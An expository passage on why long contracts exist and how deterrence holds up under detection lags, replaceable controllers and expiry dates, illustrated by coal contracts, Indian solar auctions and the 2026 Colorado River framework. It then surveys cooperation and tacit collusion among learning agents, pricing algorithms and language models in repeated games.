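Long contracts are common where one side has to invest in something of little use with any other partner. A utility that builds a power station beside a mine can't easily change suppliers, and the mine's owner may then demand a higher price. Economists call this hold-up. A long contract with terms that courts enforce reduces the risk.

Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, tested this explanation on 277 contracts between American coal suppliers and electric utilities. The parties signed longer contracts when relationship-specific investments mattered more. Kerkvliet and Shogren (2001), in *The Determinants of Coal Contract Duration for the Powder River Basin*, found the same tendency in 89 contracts signed between 1972 and 1984. Contracts were longer when mines had invested in reserves and when utilities had built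 generating units suited to a particular coal.

They also found that utilities and mines that had dealt with each other before signed shorter contracts. Trust may have replaced some of the formal commitment, as the theory of relational contracts suggests, though experienced traders might also have been better at finding new partners.

Firms choose their investments and contracts together, which weakens these correlations as evidence. Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, used the Clean Air Act Amendment of 1990 as an outside change in how utilities bought coal. The law's design let Kacker compare changes across groups of contracts, and the results broadly supported the theory's predictions about what happens when investments become less specific.

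The coal studies explain why parties sign long contracts, but not how far the parties can rely on them. Nicholas Ryan's *Holding Up Green Energy* (2021) addresses this with data on solar auctions in India. Developers sell power to state-owned distribution companies under contracts that typically last 25 years. Some of these buyers pay late or try to renegotiate the price, and once the panels are in place, the developer has little choice but to wait.

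Ryan could separate this risk from other costs because plants in the same states sold their power in two ways. In some auctions the state was the buyer, and in others the central government acted as an intermediary between the state and the developer. Even with a signed contract, developers charged in advance for the risk of breach. The payment risk of an average state raised the price of solar power by 10%, and central government involvement eliminated this premium. States also bought less solar power when the price was higher.

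### The Colorado River guidelines

The Colorado River is an example of a long agreement reaching its expiry date. State governments and federal agencies, rather than automated controllers, made the choices.

In 2007, during a severe drought, the seven states that share the Colorado River agreed on how to run its two largest reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead. The Department of the Interior's *Colorado River Interim Guidelines for Lower Basin Shortages* (2007) put the agreement into effect. The guidelines tied releases from Powell and cuts in deliveries from Mead to the water levels in the lakes, so that users would know in advance when they would lose water and how much. The rules were to last for a "long – but not permanent – period" and covered operations through 2026.

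The guidelines included provisions for their own expiry. The department had to start a formal review by the end of 2020. If nothing replaced the guidelines, operations would revert to assumptions from an earlier study. Users that had left conserved water in Lake Mead could still take delivery of it until the end of 2036, so they did not need to empty their accounts before the guidelines expired. The department also stated that operating under the guidelines would not prejudice any state's legal position, which made it safer for states with unresolved claims to cooperate.

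Even so, the states didn't agree on a successor in the formal process that ran from June 2023 to 21 August 2026, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations*. KJZZ's *Arizona water agencies are in court over the Colorado River* (2026) reports that the three downstream states (Arizona, California and Nevada) offered new cuts. The four upstream states offered none, arguing that they already receive less snowmelt but still have to send a fixed amount of water downstream.

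The Department of the Interior then imposed its own plan. By then, Powell and Mead together held 12.5 million acre-feet, less than at any time since before Powell began filling in 1963, according to the department's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026). The plan cuts the downstream states' normal 7.5 million acre-feet a year by 1.25 million in both 2027 and 2028. The National Law Review's *Interior's Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* puts the cuts at 27.1% for Arizona, 16.7% for Nevada and 10% for California. The upstream states face no mandatory federal cuts.

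Levin's condition suggests one reason for the deadlock. Parties compare an agreement with what they would get without one, and the federal fallback turned out to contain no mandatory cuts for the upstream states. Those states could not be certain of this during the talks, though, and they still face a possible lawsuit over the water they owe downstream. The drought also left less water to share just as the old rules were ending, so we can't separate the effects of the expiry date and the shortage from this case alone.

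The new framework lasts through 2036, but the department expects to replace the detailed guidelines every two years. It will give priority to joint recommendations that the states submit by 1 May of the second year. California's negotiator, JB Hamby, called the plan "a bridge, not a permanent solution" in KUNC's *Colorado is spared from mandatory cuts as feds finalize Colorado River rules* (2026).

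This schedule gives the states regular chances to reach a deal, but two-year rules offer less certainty to a farm district considering a canal repair that would take 20 years to pay for itself. Joskow's results suggest that such investors would want longer commitments. The framework allows programmes that credit users for the water they conserve and prevent others from claiming it, but each set of guidelines will determine how much is permitted.

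Enforcement through the courts has been slow. Nevada sued on 24 August 2026, three days after the decision, asking the court to cancel the plan. Arizona moved to join the suit on 16 October. The suit doesn't ask for an immediate pause, and the new rules have applied since 1 October (KJZZ, *Arizona moves to join Colorado River lawsuit alongside Nevada*, 2026). In early November the federal government asked for more time to respond (Klepp, *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*, 2026).

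### Adding the chance of replacement

A controller may last for only a fraction of a contract's term. Engineers retrain it, install updates or change suppliers, and an owner may sell it along with the asset.

Replacement weakens deterrence if the decision-maker ignores everything that happens afterwards. This could be a manager about to change jobs, an owner about to sell, or a controller whose designer treats replacement as the end of the task. Suppose replacement is equally likely at any moment, at a rate of h per year, so that the average tenure is 1/h years. The decision-maker then discounts both the gain from a breach and the later loss at β + h instead of β, and the longest detection lag that still deters a breach becomes

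L = ln(1 + ℓ/g)/(β + h).

As before, g is the gain per step from the breach and ℓ is the loss per step under punishment. A 5% annual rate gives β = 0.0488.

| Average tenure | Longest lag if the loss equals the gain | Longest lag if the loss is 10 times the gain |
|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 14 years | 49 years |
| 20 years | 7.0 years | 24 years |
| 10 years | 4.7 years | 16 years |
| 3 years | 1.8 years | 6.3 years |
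| 1 year | 8 months | 2.3 years |
| 3 months | 2 months | 7 months |
| 1 month | 3 weeks | 10 weeks |

When controllers serve for three years on average, the chance of replacement accounts for almost nine tenths of the total discounting, so the interest rate has little effect.

Slow monitoring then becomes a serious problem. Reports on Kansas wells lag by 14 months. With that lag, the threat would still deter a decision-maker with an average tenure of three years if the loss equalled the gain. If the average tenure were one year, the loss would have to be at least 2.4 times the gain. Monthly accounts are frequent enough for a three-month tenure, but they are too slow for a one-month tenure unless the loss is larger than the gain.

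Replacing a controller on a fixed date is worse than replacing it at random times with the same average interval, because it brings back the problem of a known end. If an update arrives on the first of every month and neighbours take a week to notice a breach, a decision-maker that ignores losses after its replacement can overdraw without consequence in the last week of each month.

Replacing the injured neighbour's controller can also weaken deterrence if the new controller doesn't know about the breach. Suppose a neighbour punishes a breach until its controller is replaced, which takes three years on average, and then cooperates again. With g = ℓ and an offender that stays in place, the neighbour has to detect a breach within about two and a half years to deter it, instead of 14. A new controller might also mistake a neighbour's justified punishment for a fresh breach and retaliate.

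### When the history outlasts the player

None of this matters if the operator bears the later losses and remembers what happened. A utility that updates its software still owes the water it took before the update. The operator's δ depends on its own prospects, so h should cover the chance that the operator leaves, not the chance that it installs a new controller. On the mid-Columbia, the hourly accounts recorded water debts by owner, regardless of which software ran the dams.

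Selling the asset also changes the operator, but a public record can preserve the seller's incentive to cooperate. If a record of cheating would cost the next owner 2 units a year forever, a buyer who discounts at 5% would pay 40 units less for the asset, so the seller would bear the loss. This works only if the neighbours hold the new owner responsible for the old owner's conduct and the buyer knows they will.

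Cooperation can continue even if every owner cares only about its own tenure. Jacques Crémer showed in 1986 how an organisation can sustain cooperation among members who all eventually leave, and Michihiro Kandori proved a folk theorem for overlapping generations of players in 1992. Under this theorem, patient players can sustain the usual range of payoffs if they live long enough and overlap for long enough.

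For example, suppose the two operating licences on the shared power line each change hands every ten rounds, with the handovers five rounds apart. Each owner keeps to its share for nine rounds and overdraws in its tenth, when nobody can punish it. The neighbour expects this and keeps to its own share anyway. After any other breach, the holders of both licences overdraw permanently.

An owner then earns 3 in eight of its rounds, 0 in the round when its neighbour leaves and 5 in its own last round. The total is 29, compared with 10 if both always overdrew. The final reward discourages owners from overdrawing shortly before their last round. An owner that overdrew in round nine would get 5 and then 1, for a total of 6, while one that waited would get 3 and then 5, for a total of 8.

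The arrangement depends on newcomers knowing what happened before they arrived. In round five, an owner has to accept 0 so that its departing neighbour can take 5. The owner would get 1 by overdrawing, and only the next holder of the neighbour's licence could punish it. If that newcomer can't see the record, the owner has no reason to accept 0. The departing owner then loses its reward, and the five rounds between handovers become a short game with a known end. V. Bhaskar studied this problem in 1998 in a model where the young support the old, and found that cooperation can break down when each generation sees only part of the past.

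For infrastructure, the simplest safeguard is to keep the record outside the controller. A new controller could then read each neighbour's current standing and outstanding debts without needing the full history.

### The operator's horizon and the controller's

An operator with a long future and a good record may still run a controller that ignores both. In the earlier example, the upstream and downstream owners' future cooperation is worth 840 units to them. Suppose a controller makes decisions every five minutes with γ = 0.99, and its reward includes the whole joint gain of 60 units a year, spread evenly over the steps. It would value all future cooperation at about 0.06 units, so it would breach if a price spike offered a gain of 1 unit. In practice, its reward might include nothing for cooperation, because the annual bonus goes to the owner's accounts department.

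The operator can keep such decisions away from the controller by setting a minimum flow and letting the controller optimise within that limit. The operator can also deduct the expected penalty from the controller's reward immediately, as with the monthly accounts. If the neighbour has a 10% chance of detecting a breach and would then end the relationship, the deduction should be 84 units.

That charge needs regular updating. Under a 20-year contract with a 10% chance of renewal, the value of future cooperation falls from 756 units in the first year to 78 in the last, so the charge should fall from about 76 to 8. A controller that kept using the original charge would cooperate when its owner would prefer to cheat.

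The owner's neighbours would welcome this error. If they knew that the owner couldn't change the controller, they could rely on its cooperation until the expiry date. But the owner can't give them that assurance if it can install an update overnight. A rule requiring advance notice of changes would help, because the neighbours could prepare their response before the new controller started.

If the threat of punishment has prevented breaches for ten years, the operating records contain no examples of punishment. A controller retrained only on those records has no evidence that overdrawing would harm its owner, so the designer has to add the consequences through simulation, a charge or a fixed limit.

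## What learning agents do when the horizon is longer

A controller with the right objective still has to find a good policy, and learners may never reach a cooperative equilibrium that the folk theorems allow. Suppose two controllers on the shared line learn by trial and error, and neither has learned to punish anything. Each tries overdrawing, gets 5 units instead of 3, and overdraws more often. Once both overdraw, a controller that tries restraint alone gets 0 instead of 1, so it learns to keep overdrawing, even though mutual restraint is also an equilibrium.

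Each controller also has to learn about a neighbour that keeps changing. In most multi-agent experiments, each agent treats the others as part of its environment. Garrido-Merchán points out that this is correct if the others' policies are fixed, but wrong while they are learning. Theorems rule out any general guarantee of reaching an equilibrium when no player's learning rule uses the others' payoffs. Noisy independent learners also tend to settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium, even if another would give everyone a higher payoff.

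### Patient agents that defected more

Leibo and colleagues directly tested the effect of the training discount factor in Gathering and a second game, Wolfpack, where two wolves chase prey across a grid. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are close. A wolf defects by capturing the prey alone.

In both games, agents with a higher γ defected more readily. According to Leibo and colleagues, the likely reason in Gathering is that attacking a rival benefits the attacker only later, when it can collect apples undisturbed. For example, an agent might give up half an apple a step for 10 steps to chase and hit its rival, then collect an extra half apple a step for 25 steps.

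| | Discounted cost of the attack | Discounted gain |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 3.3 apples | 1.6 apples |
| γ = 0.99 | 4.8 apples | 10.0 apples |

Only patient agents, those with a high discount factor γ, learned to attack their rivals. When apples were very abundant, even these agents did not learn to attack, because the apples grew back faster than they could eat them.

This explanation doesn't apply to Wolfpack. A lone capture gives an immediate reward, while a wolf that waits for its partner gets a larger reward later, so patience should favour cooperation there. Leibo and colleagues report the opposite and don't explain why. Raising γ also makes values harder to learn, as the earlier examples showed, so the effect may not come from patience alone.

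Other settings of the learning algorithm also affected how often agents defected. Agents that trained on a larger store of past experience defected less in both games. Larger neural networks led to more defection in Gathering but less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this difference to the difficulty of the skills involved, since aiming at a rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone. A learner may therefore cooperate or defect partly because that behaviour is easier to learn.

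Perolat and colleagues compared agents with γ = 0.99 and agents with γ = 0.9 in the commons harvest game by putting both types in the same group and plotting what each type earned as the mix changed. We can't tell from earnings alone which agents limited their harvesting, because a group can also earn more by shooting some of its members out of the orchard.

### A public-goods game with the opposite result

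In *Emergence of Cooperation in N-Person Dilemmas through Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Barbosa, Costa and colleagues found that agents cooperated more as the discount factor γ rose. Five players each decide whether to contribute 1 unit to a common pot. The game doubles the pot and divides it equally among all five, so each contribution returns only 0.4 units to the contributor. If everyone contributes, each player gains 1 unit a round, but a player who stops while the other four continue gains 1.6.

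If a single defection led everyone to defect permanently, cooperation would be an equilibrium for γ of at least 0.6/1.6, or 0.375. An agent with a lower γ has no reason to contribute, whatever the others threaten.

Two differences help explain why γ had opposite effects in this game and in Gathering. First, defection in the public-goods game raises an agent's reward immediately, and any loss comes later, through the other players' responses, whereas aggression in Gathering lowers the agent's reward at first and raises it later. A higher γ gives more weight to later rewards, so it encourages cooperation only if cooperation increases those rewards. Second, the agents in the public-goods game could observe and respond to what others did in the previous round, while the Gathering agents saw only the current image.

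But the standard agents in the public-goods study remembered only their own last action and whether at least two of the other four had contributed in the previous round, so one or two defectors went unnoticed. If all five were contributing, one could stop and earn 1.6 units a round without the other four observing any change. Full cooperation among these agents therefore could not have been an equilibrium, however patient they were.

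The learning agents cooperated about 35% of the time anyway, probably because they experimented so little. Each agent trained for 20,000 rounds and took a random action in one round out of 1,000, or about 20 times in all. Cooperation ranged from less than 10% to almost 80% depending on how often the agents experimented. High cooperation among agents that rarely experimented may only mean that they had not yet learned that defecting brought higher rewards.

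A better-informed agent did develop something like a conditional strategy. It remembered exactly how many players had contributed, and it used an actor-critic method, which learns the probability of each action separately from its value. Barbosa and colleagues report the average probabilities these agents learned:

| Contributors last round | Chance that a contributor contributes again | Chance that a non-contributor contributes |
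|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 58% |
| 1 | 18% | 6% |
| 2 | 24% | 2% |
| 3 | 61% | 2% |
| 4 | 99.95% | 2% |
| 5 | 60% | – |

Groups settled with four contributors and one free rider, for a cooperation rate of just over 80%. The free rider earns 1.6 units a round and each of the others earns 0.6. If a second player stops contributing, it earns 1.2 units that round, but contributions soon collapse. Once nobody contributes, each player has a 58% chance of contributing again, and about one time in four exactly four of them do.

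To get these results, the experimenters took one agent from each training run and tested them together, so no agent had trained with the others in its group. This is a harder test than most harvest studies use, and it is closer to the situation of an operator whose neighbour installs a new controller.

### What a policy can remember

An agent can punish a breach only if its current observation still shows some trace of the breach. The agents in the commons harvest game choose actions from their current view of the map, which may show that an orchard is thin but not which agent thinned it. Even an agent that remembered an earlier offence could not tell which neighbour had committed it, because all the other agents appear in the same colour. An agent can still shoot another that is currently eating in its patch, which is roughly what the mature groups learned to do.

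A higher γ cannot provide the missing information. If neither neighbour can react to what a controller did yesterday, a patient controller correctly learns that yesterday's actions can harm it later only through their effect on the resource.

Adding recent history to the observation solves this, but the number of cases grows quickly. Two operators with two choices each can produce 4 different rounds, 16 pairs of rounds and about a million sequences of ten. A table covering every possible month of five-minute steps would be impossibly large. A running account, like the hourly water accounts on the mid-Columbia, reduces the history to what each operator owes, which can be added to a controller's observation as one more number.

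Wu gives harvest agents a summary of this kind in the form of reputations. An agent raises its opinion of another when it sees that agent do something the designer has labelled prosocial, lowers it when the act is labelled antisocial, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Agents then average their opinions with those of others within a set distance, which can be zero, a few squares or the whole map. An agent's reputation is the average of the latest opinions about it. In Harvest, sharing opinions this way raised the agents' rewards from the game and made their behaviour more peaceful and sustainable.

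This result doesn't isolate the effect of memory. An agent's reputation is also part of its own reward, so bad conduct lowers its reward even if no other agent retaliates.

### A folk theorem for learning agents

*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that learners with limited memory can stay at almost any outcome the folk theorem allows. The agents use ordinary Q-learning. Each agent rates every action after every possible recent history, and learns independently of the others.

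We can see what the theorem claims by using the shared line with a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose each controller remembers one round and shows restraint only if both did so last time. After a breach, both overdraw, which makes them overdraw again in the next round, so this short memory is enough for permanent punishment. The correct ratings for each controller are:

| Last round | Restraint | Overdrawing |
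|---|---|---|
| Both showed restraint | 30 | 14 |
| Anything else | 9 | 10 |

If the controllers start with ratings close to these and revise them in small enough steps, with high probability they keep choosing the same actions forever. More generally, for any feasible payoffs that give each player more than its minmax payoff, some strategy with a long enough memory yields payoffs as close to these as desired, and Q-learners that start near that strategy are likely to stay there.

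The proof needs several conditions:

- The players are patient enough, and their memories are long enough for the agreement in question.
- They see every past action without error.
- The equilibrium is strict, meaning that any change by one player makes that player worse off.
- The learning steps are small and shrink each time an agent returns to the same history and action.
- The agents start close to the equilibrium.

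The last condition is the most restrictive. The underlying theorem applies to every strict subgame-perfect equilibrium, including permanent overdrawing. In that equilibrium, restraint is rated 9 and overdrawing 10 after any history, and controllers that start near those ratings are just as likely to stay there. The theorem does not predict which of the two outcomes controllers with blank ratings would reach. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues do not establish how large the set of starting points around each equilibrium is, or how long convergence takes.

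The paper's result is about agents that start near a collusive equilibrium, so it does not establish the broader conclusion that collusion is an inherent feature of multi-agent learning.

Correct ratings don't guarantee good payoffs while the agents are still experimenting, either. Suppose each controller on the shared line accidentally overdraws when it meant to show restraint, or the reverse, in one round out of 200. Mutual restraint then lasts about 100 rounds on average, but restoring it takes about 40,000, because both controllers have to try restraint in the same round. They would spend more than 99% of their time punishing each other, even with nearly perfect ratings. A punishment that ended after two or three rounds would reduce their payoffs far less, though it might require a slightly longer memory.

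An infrastructure controller that followed the theorem's schedule of small, shrinking learning steps would hardly learn at all after some years, so it would adjust slowly to a new neighbour.

Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove a similar theorem for agents that adjust their action probabilities directly, usually over many separate episodes. The agents' observed behaviour converges to that of the target equilibrium, but their plans may differ from the equilibrium's after histories that never occur. An operator could therefore see years of perfect cooperation without learning whether its controller would still respond to a breach.

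A version of the result also holds with noisy meters, even if each player sees a different signal. Agents that start near a set of limited-memory strategies are likely to stay there if switching to another limited-memory strategy would make any player strictly worse off. But these strategies aren't always equilibria in the standard theory. When each player has private information, that theory requires players to keep updating their beliefs about one another over the whole history, and a learner with limited memory usually can't represent strategies that do this.

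### Paying for cooperation during training

Recent work has often changed the agents' incentives instead of relying on future punishment. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) note in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* that independent learners often end up in mutual defection unless someone modifies their rewards. Their method, DRIVE, has agents exchange part of their rewards.

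After each step, an agent that did at least as well as it expected sends its neighbours the reward it received. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own recent average and sends back the difference, which both use to adjust the rewards they learn from. Suppose one controller on the shared line overdraws and gets 5, while its neighbour gets 0 and has recently averaged about 0. The difference is −5, so the first controller's reward drops to 0 and the neighbour's rises to 5. The first controller therefore no longer gains by exploiting its neighbour. If both show restraint and have been averaging 3, their rewards don't change.

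DRIVE calculates its transfers from the rewards, so it needs no retuning if every payoff doubles or rises by a fixed amount. Some earlier methods used fixed transfers and stopped working after such changes. Altmann and colleagues prove that DRIVE makes cooperation individually rational in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they don't claim that learning always converges to it.

If the controllers had separate owners, the transfers would have to be in real money. If an operator installed DRIVE but no money changed hands, its controller would not act on the operator's true payoffs, and the operator would profit by switching DRIVE off. Enforceable payments between the operators could remove that incentive.

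### Agents that aim at long-run results

In 2018, Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer proposed a method that uses an agent's average reward to decide when it should cooperate. The agent first learns two policies in simulation, one that maximises the group's total reward and one that maximises its own. It then cooperates if its average reward is above a threshold set between what it would earn with a cooperative partner and with a defector, and defects if it is below. The agent doesn't need to see its partner's actions, so the method would suit operators that can measure their own income but not their neighbours' use.

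The drawback is slow detection. Suppose the threshold on the shared line is 1.5, halfway between 3 for mutual restraint and 0 for being exploited. If the average runs from the first round, a neighbour that cooperates for ten years and then overdraws can continue for another ten before the average falls below 1.5. An operator that discounts at 5% a year loses a lot from this delay and would want a moving average over a shorter period, though that would bring more false alarms.

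Kim, Riemer and colleagues, in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, designed agents that also try to influence what others learn. Their 2022 method, FURTHER, infers the others' current policies and how those policies change, and chooses actions to maximise the average reward the agent will get once everyone's behaviour has settled.

In one test, two players get a reward only if they choose the same option. Matching on B gives the FURTHER agent 2 and its partner 1, while matching on S gives the agent 1 and the partner 2. The partner is a simple Q-learner that starts with a preference for S. The FURTHER agent kept choosing B, though it got no reward, until the partner's rating of S had fallen so far that the partner switched to B.

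A comparison method called LILI also modelled the partner's learning but maximised discounted reward, and it often settled for S. With γ = 0.99, giving up 1 unit a step now to earn 2 a step later is worthwhile only if the wait is shorter than about 69 steps. LILI did worse than the average-reward method at every γ that Kim and colleagues tried, and its learning became unstable as γ approached 1.

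Two FURTHER agents consistently reached the better outcome in a game with two ways to coordinate, one worth 8 to each player and the other worth 4. FURTHER also won 60.6% of simulated robot wrestling matches against LILI, and it outperformed LILI in battles between teams of 25.

The main tests didn't include a Prisoner's Dilemma or a commons game. In the first test, the agent used its long horizon to get its own preferred outcome, which was the worse of the two for its partner. Such a controller at an upstream dam might hold out for better terms in the same way. The method also assumes that the system can move between all its states, so its theory doesn't cover an aquifer or an orchard that can collapse permanently.

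### Pricing algorithms

Economists have studied long-horizon learners most closely in markets, where cooperation between sellers means higher prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) describes the best-known experiment, in which two Q-learning programs repeatedly set prices for competing products. Each program chose from 15 prices based on both prices from the previous round, so it had 225 possible situations to learn about. The discount factor was 0.95.

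The programs had no instructions to collude and no way to communicate. They typically ended up earning 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made over one-shot competition. When the experimenters forced one program to cut its price, the other did too, and both then returned to high prices over several rounds.

The horizon mostly had the effect that repeated-game theory predicts. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor to 0.35, the learners' share of the cartel's extra profit fell to about 16%. At even lower discount factors, it rose again slightly. They attribute this rise to the fact that the discount factor also changes how fast a Q-learner revises its ratings.

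Training took hundreds of thousands of rounds. If a firm set a new price every five minutes, 500,000 rounds would take almost five years, so firms would probably have to train such programs in simulation first.

Other researchers dispute whether these programs learn to punish. Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel examined how the algorithm works in 2022 and found no immediate reason for alarm. Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza showed that even algorithms with no memory, which cannot punish, can cooperate for a while.

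The shared line shows how this can happen. In this example, neither controller has memory and both have a γ of 0, so each rates an action only by its immediate payoff. Each new payoff moves the action's rating a tenth of the way towards that payoff. Both controllers start by rating overdrawing at 4 and restraint at 2.

1. Both overdraw and get 1 each, so the rating of overdrawing falls. After 11 rounds it is 1.94, below the rating of restraint.
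2. Both switch to restraint in the same round and get 3 each. The rating of restraint climbs towards 3.
3. A controller that now overdraws as an experiment gets 5, but a single success raises its rating of overdrawing only to 2.25. It takes about five such experiments to lift that rating above 3.

If each controller experiments once in 1,000 rounds, mutual restraint can last for several thousand rounds, even though neither controller is patient or threatens the other. An observer looking only at their payoffs might mistake this for a successful agreement.

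A forced price cut is a better test for punishment than high profits, but a rival's price may change after any unfamiliar event, so experimenters can also force a price rise. A program that reacts to both in the same way is probably not punishing its rival. This matters because cooperation based on punishment should respond to the discount factor and the detection lag, whereas cooperation based on slow learning should depend mainly on how often the programs experiment.

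Electricity operators can face both kinds of cooperation at once. Suppose two battery owners each have 10 megawatt-hours of already-paid-for energy to sell in the evening. The price per megawatt-hour is 50 dollars if both sell everything, 61 dollars if one holds back a fifth of its energy, and 75 dollars if both do.

| | Owner's income | Other owner's income |
|---|---|---|
| Both sell everything | $500 | $500 |
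| One holds back, the other sells everything | $488 | $610 |
| Both hold back | $600 | $600 |

For the owners, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which holding back output is cooperation. They can sustain it if their daily discount factor is above about 0.09. Customers then pay 1,200 dollars for 16 megawatt-hours instead of 1,000 dollars for 20. The owners might also need to limit output to protect the feeder, which benefits everyone on it. Their controllers would learn both behaviours from similar rewards, and longer horizons and better records of each other's output could strengthen both. A regulator that wanted only the feeder protection would have to set the feeder limit itself or monitor prices separately.

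### Language models in repeated games

A language-model agent usually reads a description of the game and the history of play in its prompt, so it can respond to the horizon without training on the game. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between commercial models and classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. They varied the horizon by setting the probability that the game continued after each round to 90%, 75% or 25%, depending on the tournament.

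With payoffs like those on the shared line, cooperation can be an equilibrium at the two higher probabilities but not at 25%. Google's Gemini models adjusted to this, cooperating in only about 2% of their moves in the tournament with the shortest horizon. OpenAI's models still cooperated about 96% of the time, and other players exploited them. The models' written reasons often mentioned how long the game might last. Since the two companies' models behaved so differently with the same information and payoffs, an operator could not predict a neighbour's behaviour from the horizon alone.

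Other tests used a fixed length, such as the ten-round games in *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (Elif Akata and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner defected once, much like a player using permanent punishment. On a line with noisy meters, a controller that behaved this way could permanently stop cooperating because of one false reading.

Giorgio Piatti and colleagues describe a simulation of commons games called GovSim in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In its fishing version, five agents share a lake where the remaining fish double each month, up to a limit of 100 tonnes, so the group can take 50 tonnes a month indefinitely. Most models let the resource collapse, and even the best one preserved it in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents could talk to each other between harvests, unlike those in the standard harvest games. Runs lasted at most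 12 months, so they don't show whether groups that survived the first year would have survived a second.

These percentages are a poor guide to current systems because the models are several generations old. The differences between models facing the same horizon are probably more informative than any single rate.

### Separately owned systems outside the laboratory

None of these experiments tested controllers that belong to separate operators and share a physical resource without resets. Researchers could repeat a failed simulation as often as they liked, and one company or research group chose the algorithms for all the agents.

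The nearest real-world evidence comes from a 2020 paper by Stephanie Assad and three co-authors. It covers German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available. In areas with two competing stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software. When both did, margins rose by about 28%, but only after roughly a year. This delay is consistent with programs gradually learning not to undercut each other in a market that never resets. Unlike players in a harvest game, the stations share customers rather than a stock they can deplete. The researchers had no list of which stations used the software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in how each station set its prices.
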